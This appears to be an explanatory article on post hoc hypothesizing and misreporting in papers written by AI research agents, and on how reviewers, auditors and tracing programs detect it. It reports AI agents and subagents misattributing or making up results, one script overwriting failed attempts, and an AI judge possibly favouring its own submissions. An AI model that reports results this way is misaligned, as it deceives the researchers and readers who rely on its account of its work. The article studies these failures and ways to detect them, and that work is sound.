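They searched the agent's files for 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. Forty-five were settings or similar values rather than results. Of the other 211, 158 had the right source, 47 were misattributed (they appeared in the files only as something else), and six did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included many numbers that looked easy to trace. After correcting for that, roughly a quarter to a third of reported results lacked the right source, and about 81% of those were misattributed.

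Some of the errors are ones a tired person might make. Agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one seed's result as the average over several seeds. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

That last example raises a problem for the whole exercise, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something in them by accident. To test their automatic checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported numbers by seven in the last decimal place, which made them certainly wrong, and 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files. Under their labelling rules, an invented number that matched some other quantity would count as misattributed. Even if agents had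 made up all 53 unsupported numbers, most might have ended up in the "wrong source" column.

It's unlikely to be that bad. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that only a few of the matches came from unrelated lines such as timers, and the rest came from sources such as a different run of a similar experiment. But the annotators mainly saw the entries whose wording best fitted the claim, which would make an accidental match look more meaningful than it was, so four in five is probably too high. On the other hand, the six numbers with no source may not have been invented. An agent may have calculated a number while writing and never saved it, or quoted it from an earlier paper.

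The split also covers only numbers. A paper can describe an experiment that never happened without reporting a number for it, and half of the submissions claimed some work that the agent hadn't done. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution, not invention. This is plausible for numbers, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of fabrication.

If the agent were copying numbers from the wrong line through carelessness, the errors should help its argument about as often as they hurt it. Carelessness would be a poor explanation if most of the misattributed numbers favoured the agent's new method. The split between misattributed and missing numbers can't show whether they did, because an error counts as "wrong source" whether it helps or hurts the argument.

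### A different judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own submissions. To check for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and checklists.

Claude passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. They disagreed on eight, and Claude was more lenient in seven of those. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents cleanest, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models, so OpenAI's lead doesn't seem to depend on having an OpenAI judge.

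Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. It failed them on 8.1% of integrity items, while the official judge failed them on 16.7%. The gap was smaller for the open-weight agents, which Claude failed on 23.9% of items and the official judge on 27.6%. This pattern is consistent with favouritism, but with 30 submissions the difference between the groups could be chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, and Claude graded most of the submissions only once.

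Claude's pass rate was twice the official judge's, but that does not overturn the benchmark's result. Claude passed seven of the 24 submissions that the official judge had failed, and five of the six that it had passed. If those proportions held for all 135 submissions, about 51 would pass and 84 would fail. This is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, but more than half of the papers would still fail under the more lenient judge.

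Both judges are AI models, and AI judges raise false alarms. *YouRA* (2026), which presents an AI research system and compares it with two others, had people check some of the problems that an automated auditor had flagged in the systems' papers. The checkers upheld 92 of 102 flags for invented methodology, 64 of 85 for faked results, and only 32 of 62 for citations that didn't exist. *YouRA* used a different auditor, so these rates don't apply to GPT-6 Astra, but they suggest that a count of AI-flagged failures needs some human checking before anyone relies on the exact number.

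### The audit of 117 papers

For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. The agents chose their own research questions and ran older models than those in *Into the Unknown*. Two of the researchers then checked each paper together with its code and logs.

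| Agent | Paper doesn't match code or results | Plan and execution don't match | Fake or faulty references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 20.5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 17.9% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 33.3% | 72% |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, so the middle column totals 28 of 117 papers (23.9%) and the first column totals 44 (38%). Zhang and colleagues label these 44 "fabricated results", a label that covers both papers with invented numbers and papers whose stated settings differ from the code. Some of the 44 would be misattribution under Alfaqeeh and colleagues' definitions, but nobody has counted how many.

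The 38% found by Zhang and colleagues is much lower than the 84% in *Into the Unknown*, even though the models were older. This is probably in large part because they checked fewer things. A paper in *Into the Unknown* had to get about 18 items right, many of them specific to its problem, and the problems were hard. Zhang and colleagues looked for broader kinds of mismatch in papers on topics the agents had picked themselves. The two figures therefore don't show that agents got worse between spring and autumn.

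Codex had by far the fewest mismatches between paper and results, perhaps partly because it planned smaller studies and so had less to misreport. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called its papers pilot studies. But Claude Code planned 10.6 experiments and strayed from its plan slightly less often than Codex did, so the size of the plan can't be the only factor.

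### Agents that gave up their claims

Agents appear fairly scrupulous in other experiments from the same year. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, thousands of dollars of computing, and no access to the human paper. The human authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

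Both papers were bad, and the reviewers firmly rejected them. But when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents had started with marketable claims and dropped them for negative results as the evidence came in. One agent overturned its own paper's main claim by testing a rival method with the same training budget. When a replication reversed the other agent's negative finding, that agent checked the statistics and found an error.

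Seven of the 11 collaborators, who study agents professionally, had predicted before the experiment that the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick, so this result surprised them. In five cases, a subagent (a helper to which the main agent had delegated a task) misreported or made up results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught all five cases before the final draft. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, with the agent recording its hypotheses and reporting a negative finding.

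Yet Claude Opus 4.8 is one of the agents that failed the integrity check on all 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*. The two results differ mostly because they measure different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that the agent had dressed up or concealed. *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for saying ten seeds when there were nine, whatever the reason, so an agent can report the direction of its findings honestly and still fail over a careless detail. The shadow evaluations also included an explicit instruction to double-check, and a sample of two papers could easily miss a habit that shows up in a larger one.

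One of the reviewers, David Africa, also doubted that the work was free of hindsight, writing that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The second reviewer, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed. The agent had set out to build a detector, failed, and written a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't work. Its new hypothesis came after the results and fitted them, but because it was negative, it looks more honest than a positive one would. If the agent told readers that its aim had changed, this is what Hollenbeck and Wright call Tharking, and the remaining fault is that a few failures are weak evidence of impossibility.

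*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this sort, which ended in November. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents on a shared preprint server. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents announced mistakes in their own work before publishing it, making 32 such corrections in total. Agents that audited headline findings against the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested.

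One agent, the editor of a journal that the agents had founded, read the code behind three submissions and found that it didn't match the claims in any of them. In one, the script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own paper, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

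Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. Two AI models rated 202 agent papers against matched human preprints, and the agents scored about two points higher on a ten-point scale, both for rigour and for keeping claims in proportion to evidence. But Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were no better than the human ones. The raters also saw only text, so they could not reliably judge whether a paper described the work correctly.

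The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded server and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. One of the journal's guest editors turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Tests of the major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Referees had already questioned these claims, so 77 of 156 is not the error rate for all the papers. Still, a paper can quote its output files perfectly and draw a headline conclusion that an obvious further test would overturn.

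### How much of this is HARKing?

Only the human figures measure HARKing itself. The psychologists answered a direct question about it, and the dissertations record earlier hypotheses that can be compared with the published ones. The 114 failures, the 44 mismatched papers and the misattributed numbers measure misreporting more broadly, and a HARKed paper could pass all of those checks. For example, the apple researcher could report her mood result accurately, with the right sample size, a working script and numbers that match her files, and still misstate what she had expected to find.

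Two of the integrity items in *Into the Unknown* are more directly relevant to post hoc hypothesizing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that submissions failed 27% of the items on keeping to the method stated beforehand and 5% of those on selective reporting. The 27% includes method changes unrelated to hindsight, such as those made because time ran out. The 5% is more relevant and looks reassuring.

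To catch an agent leaving out failed analyses, the judge needs a record of them. But 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records of the kinds the task required, which include a dated plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed, and a record of what the agent attempted. The count combines all of these, so it doesn't show how many submissions lacked the plan. An agent that keeps poor records will fail the record-keeping requirement but may escape the charge of selective reporting, because no record shows which analyses it selected from.

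*Into the Unknown* also left less room for HARKing than ordinary research does. A scientist had already set the question and the conditions for success, and the agent had access to both. It could misreport whether it met the conditions, but it couldn't as easily claim to have been asking a different question all along. Most AI scientist systems choose their own hypotheses, which leaves more room for HARKing. InnovationEval found agents reporting selectively on a more open task, but the study was too small to estimate how often this happens.

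The 936-agent experiment offers some indirect evidence. Only 22.6% of its studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported, compared with 66% of hypotheses in O'Boyle's journal articles. The share should have been far higher if the agents had routinely swapped failed hypotheses for successful ones, which is a decent reason to think agents don't always HARK. But that community, unlike most journals, gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, which removes much of the motive. The low share could also mean that the agents' ideas were poor. And an agent can HARK a null result by writing that it expected no effect.

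Zhang and colleagues' audit comes closest to a usable test. Before running anything, each agent had to write a proposal with a testable hypothesis and say what would confirm or refute it. The 23.9% rate of mismatch between plan and execution draws on this kind of material, but it counts problems such as a planned comparison missing from the code. An agent can skip a comparison and keep its hypothesis, or run everything it planned and then rewrite the hypothesis to fit the results. Where the proposals survive alongside the public papers, code and logs, someone could count how many hypotheses changed between the proposal and the paper, as O'Boyle and colleagues did for the dissertations.

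## What can a reader or reviewer tell from the paper alone?

Most readers never see an agent's proposal, code or logs, so they have to judge from the finished paper whether the hypothesis came before the results. A sign of post hoc hypothesizing helps only if it turns up more often in papers that hide a search than in papers that report a planned test. Many of the familiar signs are common in both, and Luo and colleagues found that detecting such faults from the paper alone works little better than chance.

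### Reading an abstract

The following abstract is invented. It describes a version of the apple study.

> Low blood sugar worsens mood. We therefore hypothesized that eating an apple every day would improve evening mood in students who skip breakfast. In a seven-day randomized experiment, apple eaters who skipped breakfast reported better evening mood than controls (means 6.42 and 5.90 on a ten-point scale, n = 31 and 29, t(58) = 2.10, p = 0.04). As predicted, the effect was strongest on days with morning lectures. These findings confirm that apples improve mood by steadying blood sugar.

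A reader can ask whether the theory in the paper's first sentence could have introduced the opposite result just as well. If the apple eaters had ended up in a worse mood, the paper could have opened with the slump that follows a dose of sugar on an empty stomach. A theory that fits either result didn't predict the one that occurred. Still, many honest studies test vague theories because nobody has a better one yet.

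The prediction in the second sentence is as specific as the result, with the same food, dose, outcome, time of day and kind of student. But the theory gives no reason to single out the evening. If apples work through blood sugar, the morning is the natural time to look, especially in people who haven't had breakfast. When a prediction contains details that its theory doesn't supply, the author got them somewhere else, and the results table is an obvious possible source.

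Suppose a researcher studying how apples affect students recorded mood, memory, energy and concentration, each in the morning, afternoon and evening, and could look at all the students, the breakfast skippers, the men or the women. There would be 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 possible comparisons. Even if apples had no effect, an average of 2.4 of these would be significant at the 0.05 level, and the researcher could draw a very precise hypothesis from each one.

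A very specific prediction is a bad sign only when no dated plan accompanies it and the theory doesn't explain the details, because properly preregistered predictions are also very specific.

The third sentence gives the result for 60 students who skipped breakfast but doesn't say how many students took part. The researcher may have recruited only breakfast skippers, or she may have recruited 200 students, found nothing, and then looked for a result in subgroups. An unexplained subgroup, metric or dataset is suspicious because a planned one usually comes with a reason, such as a sentence on why and how she recruited these people. But unexplained choices can also be careless, as Agent Laboratory's choices of metric seem to have been.

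The fourth sentence reports that a second prediction came true, this time without any numbers. Even if every hypothesis in a paper is true and each test has 80% power, two tests will both succeed only 64% of the time, and five will all succeed only 33% of the time. If only half of the author's hypotheses are true, each has a 42.5% chance of a significant result, and five in a row will succeed about 1.4% of the time. So when a paper reports five successes out of five, either its author predicts unusually well and used unusually large samples, or the paper has left something out.

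Those calculations assume that the tests are independent. Predictions about the same students and the same mood scores tend to succeed or fail together, so success on every prediction is weaker evidence against a paper than the 1.4% figure implies. A reported failure doesn't rule out post hoc hypothesizing either. If reviewers come to treat a null result as a sign of honesty, authors will have a reason to include a harmless one.

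The last sentence claims a mechanism, but nobody measured blood sugar. The researcher could have tested the explanation by taking readings, or by giving some students a snack with the same effect on blood sugar as an apple. If blood sugar hadn't changed, that would have been evidence against the explanation. A reader can't apply Eulig's regime-shift check, which uses an explanation to predict a new case, without data from a new case. The lack of a test bears mainly on the explanation, though. Apples could still improve mood, and the researcher could have predicted it, even if her explanation is a guess.

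The abstract doesn't give the number of comparisons she tried, report any null results or mention a dated plan. These omissions may matter more than what it contains. The number of comparisons matters most because the p-value means little without it. A p-value of 0.04 just passes the usual cut-off of 0.05 if she made one comparison, but if she made 48, the Bonferroni cut-off is about 0.001.

Abstracts are short, so a reader should check the methods section and the supplement for these things before treating their absence as a mark against the paper. Even then, how much a missing plan reveals depends on the field. Machine learning papers rarely include one, so its absence is very weak evidence of HARKing.

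A careful researcher with a registered plan could have written this same abstract. The phrase "we therefore hypothesized" is particularly poor evidence of when the hypothesis was formed if a writing assistant may have supplied it.

### Checks that need only the published numbers

Some checks can find errors without access to the data. Statcheck, a program by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, recalculates each p-value from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size minus the number of quantities the analyst estimated, here 60 − 2 = 58). A t-statistic of 2.10 with 58 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.04, so the apple abstract passes. Statcheck would have flagged a reported p-value of 0.01. Nuijten and colleagues used the program for the survey of psychology papers mentioned earlier. It reads only results in the standard format of psychology journals,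 so it's little use for a machine learning paper that reports accuracies.

GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that each student rates mood once, as a whole number from 1 to 10. The average for 31 students must then be a whole number divided by 31. A total of 198 points gives 6.39 and 199 gives 6.42, the average in the abstract, so an average of 6.40 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the test in *The GRIM Test* (2017). They could apply it to 71 psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible average. The test works only for small samples, because with 100 people or more, every average with two decimals is possible.

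Unlike both of these tools, p-curve can point to a problem even when every reported number is correct. In *P-Curve* (2014), Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons proposed plotting the significant p-values from a set of studies. If the studied effects don't exist and nobody has selected among analyses, all p-values are equally likely, so the curve is flat. Real effects produce mostly very small p-values, so the curve slopes down towards 0.05. A curve that rises towards 0.05 suggests p-hacking, because analysts who keep adjusting an analysis until it becomes significant often end up with a p-value just under 0.05.

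The rising curve appears when analysts stop at the first success. But an analyst can also run everything and keep the best result. If someone runs *n* independent tests of false ideas and reports the smallest p-value, the share of the significant reports that fall below *x* (for *x* up to 0.05) is

$\frac{1-(1-x)^n}{1-0.95^n}$

The table uses this formula, along with the usual calculation for a real effect.

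| What the author reports | Significant results with p below 0.01 | Significant results with p from 0.04 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Only test of a false idea | 20% | 20% |
| Best of 5 tests of false ideas | 22% | 18% |
| Best of 20 | 28% | 13% |
| Best of 100 | 64% | 1% |
| Only test of a true idea, 80% power | 74% | 3% |

The p-values don't bunch under 0.05 anywhere in this table. As the search gets longer, the curve looks more like the curve for a real effect, because the smallest of a hundred random p-values is usually tiny. An AI agent can easily run a hundred analyses. Overlapping analyses of one dataset would count as fewer than a hundred independent ones, but p-curve would still be less likely to catch a search the more thorough it was.

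P-curve also needs more p-values than one paper usually provides, and the user has to pick the ones that test each paper's stated hypothesis. In a HARKed paper, the author has already fitted that hypothesis to the best p-value. The single p-value in the apple abstract is still informative. Among significant results, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 are about six times as common when the hypothesis is false as when it's true and the test has 80% power. The evidence is therefore weak whether or not she predicted the result.

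All these checks start from the printed numbers, and an undisclosed choice doesn't make those numbers wrong. The apple eaters who skipped breakfast really did average 6.42, and the t-statistic and p-value are right. The numbers would be the same whether the researcher had registered her prediction a year earlier or found it in the last of 48 comparisons, so no calculation from them can show which happened.

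AI-written papers may do better on these checks than human-written ones, since code can calculate a p-value and insert it into the text without anyone retyping it. Misattributed numbers would often pass too, because a real calculation produced them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers far more often than untraceable ones.

### How AI reviewers do

Journals and conferences increasingly use language models to review papers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers about experiments that never took place. An AI agent wrote the papers, and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored them.

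ICLR accepted about 32% of its submissions that year, so the researchers set a threshold at which the models would accept the same share of real submissions. At that threshold, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the agent had presented the work. Even papers with the least persuasive presentation were accepted about as often as real submissions. At a slightly lower threshold, the highest acceptance rate for fabricated papers was 82%.

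There is some confusion about that figure. The abstract that Jiang and colleagues published with the conference version in July 2026 gives "up to 18%" and doesn't explain the change. The tables in the 2025 paper support 82%, which is also the figure on the project page for *BadScientist*. (The two numbers add up to 100, which may or may not be a coincidence.)

The reviewers often accepted papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. o3 flagged the most, raising such concerns about 26–51% of the fabricated papers, again depending on the presentation. It still gave an acceptable score to 26–52% of the papers it flagged. For o4-mini the share was 50–100%, but those percentages are based on only a handful of flagged papers. A human reviewer might note a problem and still recommend acceptance, expecting the author to fix it, but that reasoning doesn't seem to apply when the reviewer suspects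 the results are made up.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the models to check for fabrication as part of the review, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one model rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half the papers were genuine, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. When the researchers scored the models on telling the two kinds apart, accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. One version of o3 caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones.

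These models are old, and newer ones do much better on errors that a reader can find in the text. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and small slips in equations to percentages that add up to more than 100 and abstracts that contradict the rest of the paper. Twelve AI reviewers looked for them. Some were given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others were given 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

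| Errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 76.7% of the machine learning ones. Two small open models found under 3%, although one was trained on tens of thousands of conference reviews. Most systems raised few false alarms on clean copies of the papers, but their criticisms of the mathematics were often wrong.

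An author who learns that an AI reviewer found no errors learns very little without also knowing which model it was and what it was told to do. Claude Code could have written programs to check the numbers, but with the short prompt it only read the paper and replied.

The results on citations are the most relevant to post hoc hypothesizing, because a HARKed introduction usually cites earlier work as the reason for its prediction, and a reviewer has to read that work to check whether it really implied the prediction. Claude Code could have fetched the cited works but never did, even with the long prompt, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, which has to read the cited works, found 46.7%. On the machine learning papers, fetching made no clear difference, probably because the models had already been trained on that literature.

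But a HARKed paper may contain none of the planted kinds of error. Its equations can be right, its percentages can add up, and its abstract can agree with its results, because the author wrote the hypothesis to fit those results. Zubeldia and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out interpretive judgement, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate.

A claim about the manuscript's past can also change an AI reviewer's verdict. Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim had four models review 200 published papers, then told the models, in one sentence added to the prompt, that the manuscript had already been revised once. The acceptance rate rose from 4% to 18%, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 034* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*.

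Nearly all of that rise seems to come from one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which went from 15.5% to 68.5%. If the overall rates are plain averages over the four models, the other three together averaged well under 1% before the change and about 1% after it. So it's an exaggeration to conclude that AI reviewers in general are this easy to sway. The other three models were arguably too strict, since all 200 papers had been published. Some increase is also reasonable, because a revised manuscript is more likely to be ready than a first draft.

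Still, the papers hadn't changed, and the models had no way to check the sentence. "As we predicted" is also a remark about what happened before the paper reached the reviewer, and the reviewer can't verify it either. Whether it raises scores in the same way is an open question, though it would be easy to test. There is some indirect evidence. *Position* (2026), a conference paper arguing against AI-written reviews, reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores it got from AI reviewers.

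### Do AI reviews beat human ones?

Human reviewers may do worse than AI reviewers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 human reviews of 124 unpublished manuscripts with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same manuscripts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well for constructive comments on drafts. GPT-5.5 judged which review in each pair was better, and it ranked the AI review higher in 87–100% of pairs, both overall and in every area of comparison, according to a chart on King and Worthington's page for the paper. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones and cited no invented sources.

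An AI judge might favor reviews written in an AI's style. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the two researchers' checks for this included rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and asking three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

The sociologist Hendrik Erz uses language models to review his own drafts and thinks they are excellent at it. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026), he objects that the sample included little qualitative work, that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and that a language model came up with the dimensions for comparing reviews. Dolan describes the last point differently, saying that the seven areas were rapidPeer's own and that the model only decided which ones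 applied to each manuscript.

These objections may have some force, but they probably don't fully explain a win rate this high. The win rate is also consistent with the planted-error results, because an AI review that misses a third of the errors in a paper can still be better than a human review that misses more. Human reviewers miss many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three on average.

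King and Worthington measured which review a judge preferred. They didn't plant faults, and they say they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. The seven areas were theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources, and a reviewer could do well on all of them without asking when the authors formed their hypothesis. Good advice on framing might even make the problem worse. A helpful reviewer of the apple study could suggest opening with the mood result, since it's the strongest, and building the introduction towards it. That would make the paper clearer but more misleading, and it's roughly the advice Bem gave psychologists.

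None of these studies tested whether reviewers can detect HARKing. To test that, a researcher would have to give reviewers papers whose history is on record, some with the original hypothesis and some with one written after the results, and see whether they could tell them apart. The fabricated papers had no real results to fit a hypothesis to, and nobody knew which of the Harvard manuscripts, if any, had hypotheses written after the results.

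The closest thing to such a test is Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. It then ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71. The systems missed different errors, so their pooled reviews caught 93. The seven errors that all the systems missed were deletions.

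In one of those seven cases, Litvak removed a paper's disclosures about preregistration and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without them, readers had no assurance that the reported analyses weren't just the best of many, and no system flagged the omission. This was one paper, and Litvak built the benchmark with Claude's help and spot-checked the 100 errors instead of verifying them all. But the failure isn't surprising, because a reviewer can notice a missing statement only by expecting it, while most planted errors leave something on the page that looks wrong.

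A reviewer who objected to every paper without such a statement would object to many honest ones. But asking takes little effort, and Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask whether there were any unreported measures. For the apple study, the answer would be that there were four outcomes, at three times of day, in four groupings of students. A reader could then work out how many comparisons were possible.

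## What do logs, code and repeated runs reveal?

When an AI scientist system does a study, it can save the code for each analysis and a trace log, a step-by-step record of what it planned, ran and obtained. A reviewer can use these to check how many comparisons the system made instead of relying on the author's account. Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can also repeat the study with its memory of the results erased.

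### An auditor with and without the records

Luo and colleagues tested how much logs and code help an AI auditor. They had the auditor check projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misuse of metrics, and post hoc selection bias. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without, and labelled every case by hand beforehand.

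Some of the faults were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted them. For example, they created a case of leakage by changing a project's code so that the training set included the test set, then editing the trace log to match.

The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It answered yes or no for each case and explained its answer. In one condition it had the task description, the finished paper and some rules on what to look for. In the other it also had the logs and code.

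| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty cases caught, with logs and code | Sound cases flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

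The auditor's F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 combines precision, the share of the auditor's flags that are right, with recall, the share of faulty cases that it flags:

$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$

With logs and code, the auditor flagged about 78 of every 100 faulty cases and 30 of every 100 sound ones. Its precision was therefore 72% (78 of 108 flags) and its recall 78%, for an F1 of 0.75. That is not far above the 0.67 an auditor would get by flagging every case, with 50% precision and 100% recall. Accuracy is the better guide here, since flagging every case would get only half of them right.

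A log lists the experiments in order with their results, so an auditor can compare it with the paper and notice, for example, that the system ran twelve versions and reported one. Code shows what the system computed, such as whether it trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues think the logs helped mainly with benchmarks, metrics and post hoc selection, and the code with leakage and faulty evaluation. This is plausible, but they always supplied logs and code together, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

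The large improvement in detecting leakage may also be partly due to how the researchers planted the cases. If they changed the code and the log but not the paper, an auditor with only the paper could hardly have done better than guess.

For post hoc selection bias, the share of faulty cases that the auditor caught rose from 32% to 67%, while false alarms barely changed. (Luo and colleagues give a p-value below 10^-7 for each of the four improvements. The accuracies in their table imply something closer to 0.001 for this one, which is still convincing.)

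The auditor's flags would be wrong more often in ordinary use, because half of the test cases were faulty and most real papers hopefully aren't. Suppose that 100 of a conference's 1,000 submissions have post hoc selection bias. The auditor would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only about one flag in five would be right. The flags are useful for deciding which papers a person should look at more closely, but they aren't reliable enough to justify rejecting a paper. A newer model would probably do better.

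Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. This seems right, since their auditor did no better than chance without them.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers in their sample were misattributed. They also built a program that checks each number separately, since a single yes or no about a whole project doesn't tell a reader which numbers to trust. The program uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time and anyone can see how it reached that answer.

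The program first collects the numbers in the paper, except for whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It keeps the words around each number, which it takes from the surrounding 160 characters in ordinary text and from the row label, column heading and caption in a table.

It then collects every number in the files that the agent's experiments produced, along with its label, such as a column heading or a line of a log. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because the agent could have typed numbers there without running an experiment. A stored value matches a number in the paper if it rounds to that number, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749.

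A simple search that accepts any number with a match in the files will almost always accept a misattributed number, because such a number is by definition somewhere in the files. Invented numbers often match something by accident too. There are about 1,000 three-decimal numbers between 0 and 1. If an agent's files contain 2,000 results spread evenly over that range, the chance that at least one matches a given invented number is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. In the two hand-labelled samples, the simple search accepted 87% and 95% of the numbers that lacked the right source.

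The program therefore compares the words as well. Let *C* be the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the label of a matching result. The score is

$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$

The numerator is the number of words that the two sets share. The denominator grows with the number of different words in both sets, so a long label can't score high just by containing many words. If *C* has ten words, *E* has five, and they share three, the score is 3/√(12 × 10), or about 0.27. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

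A final step guards against coincidence. The program makes ten decoys by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program scores each decoy as if the paper had reported it, and certifies the real number only if it scores better than all ten.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Two stored values matched, and the better match was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for a method. This matched 24 stored values, but the best match was a training setting that scored only 0.11, so the program didn't certify the number. The human labellers agreed with the program both times.

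The program certified 85 of the 211 results with human labels, and people judged 78 of those 85 to be traceable to the right source. The share certified was higher in this sample than in the papers generally because the sample favoured traceable numbers. The program certifies only about a quarter of all the papers' numbers.

A number that the program doesn't certify is usually fine, since people could trace 80 of the 126 it left uncertified. The program sometimes missed the source because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the overlap in wording, and sometimes because a vaguely labelled log line outscored the true source. So the program can be used to establish that a number has the right source, but a missing certification is poor grounds for accusing anyone.

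Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human labellers had seen. Claude accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program accepted only seven of the 53 numbers that lacked the right source. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the program and Claude accepted the same 52, of which 51 were traceable. It makes sense to let the program certify what it can and have a language model sort the rest for a person to check.

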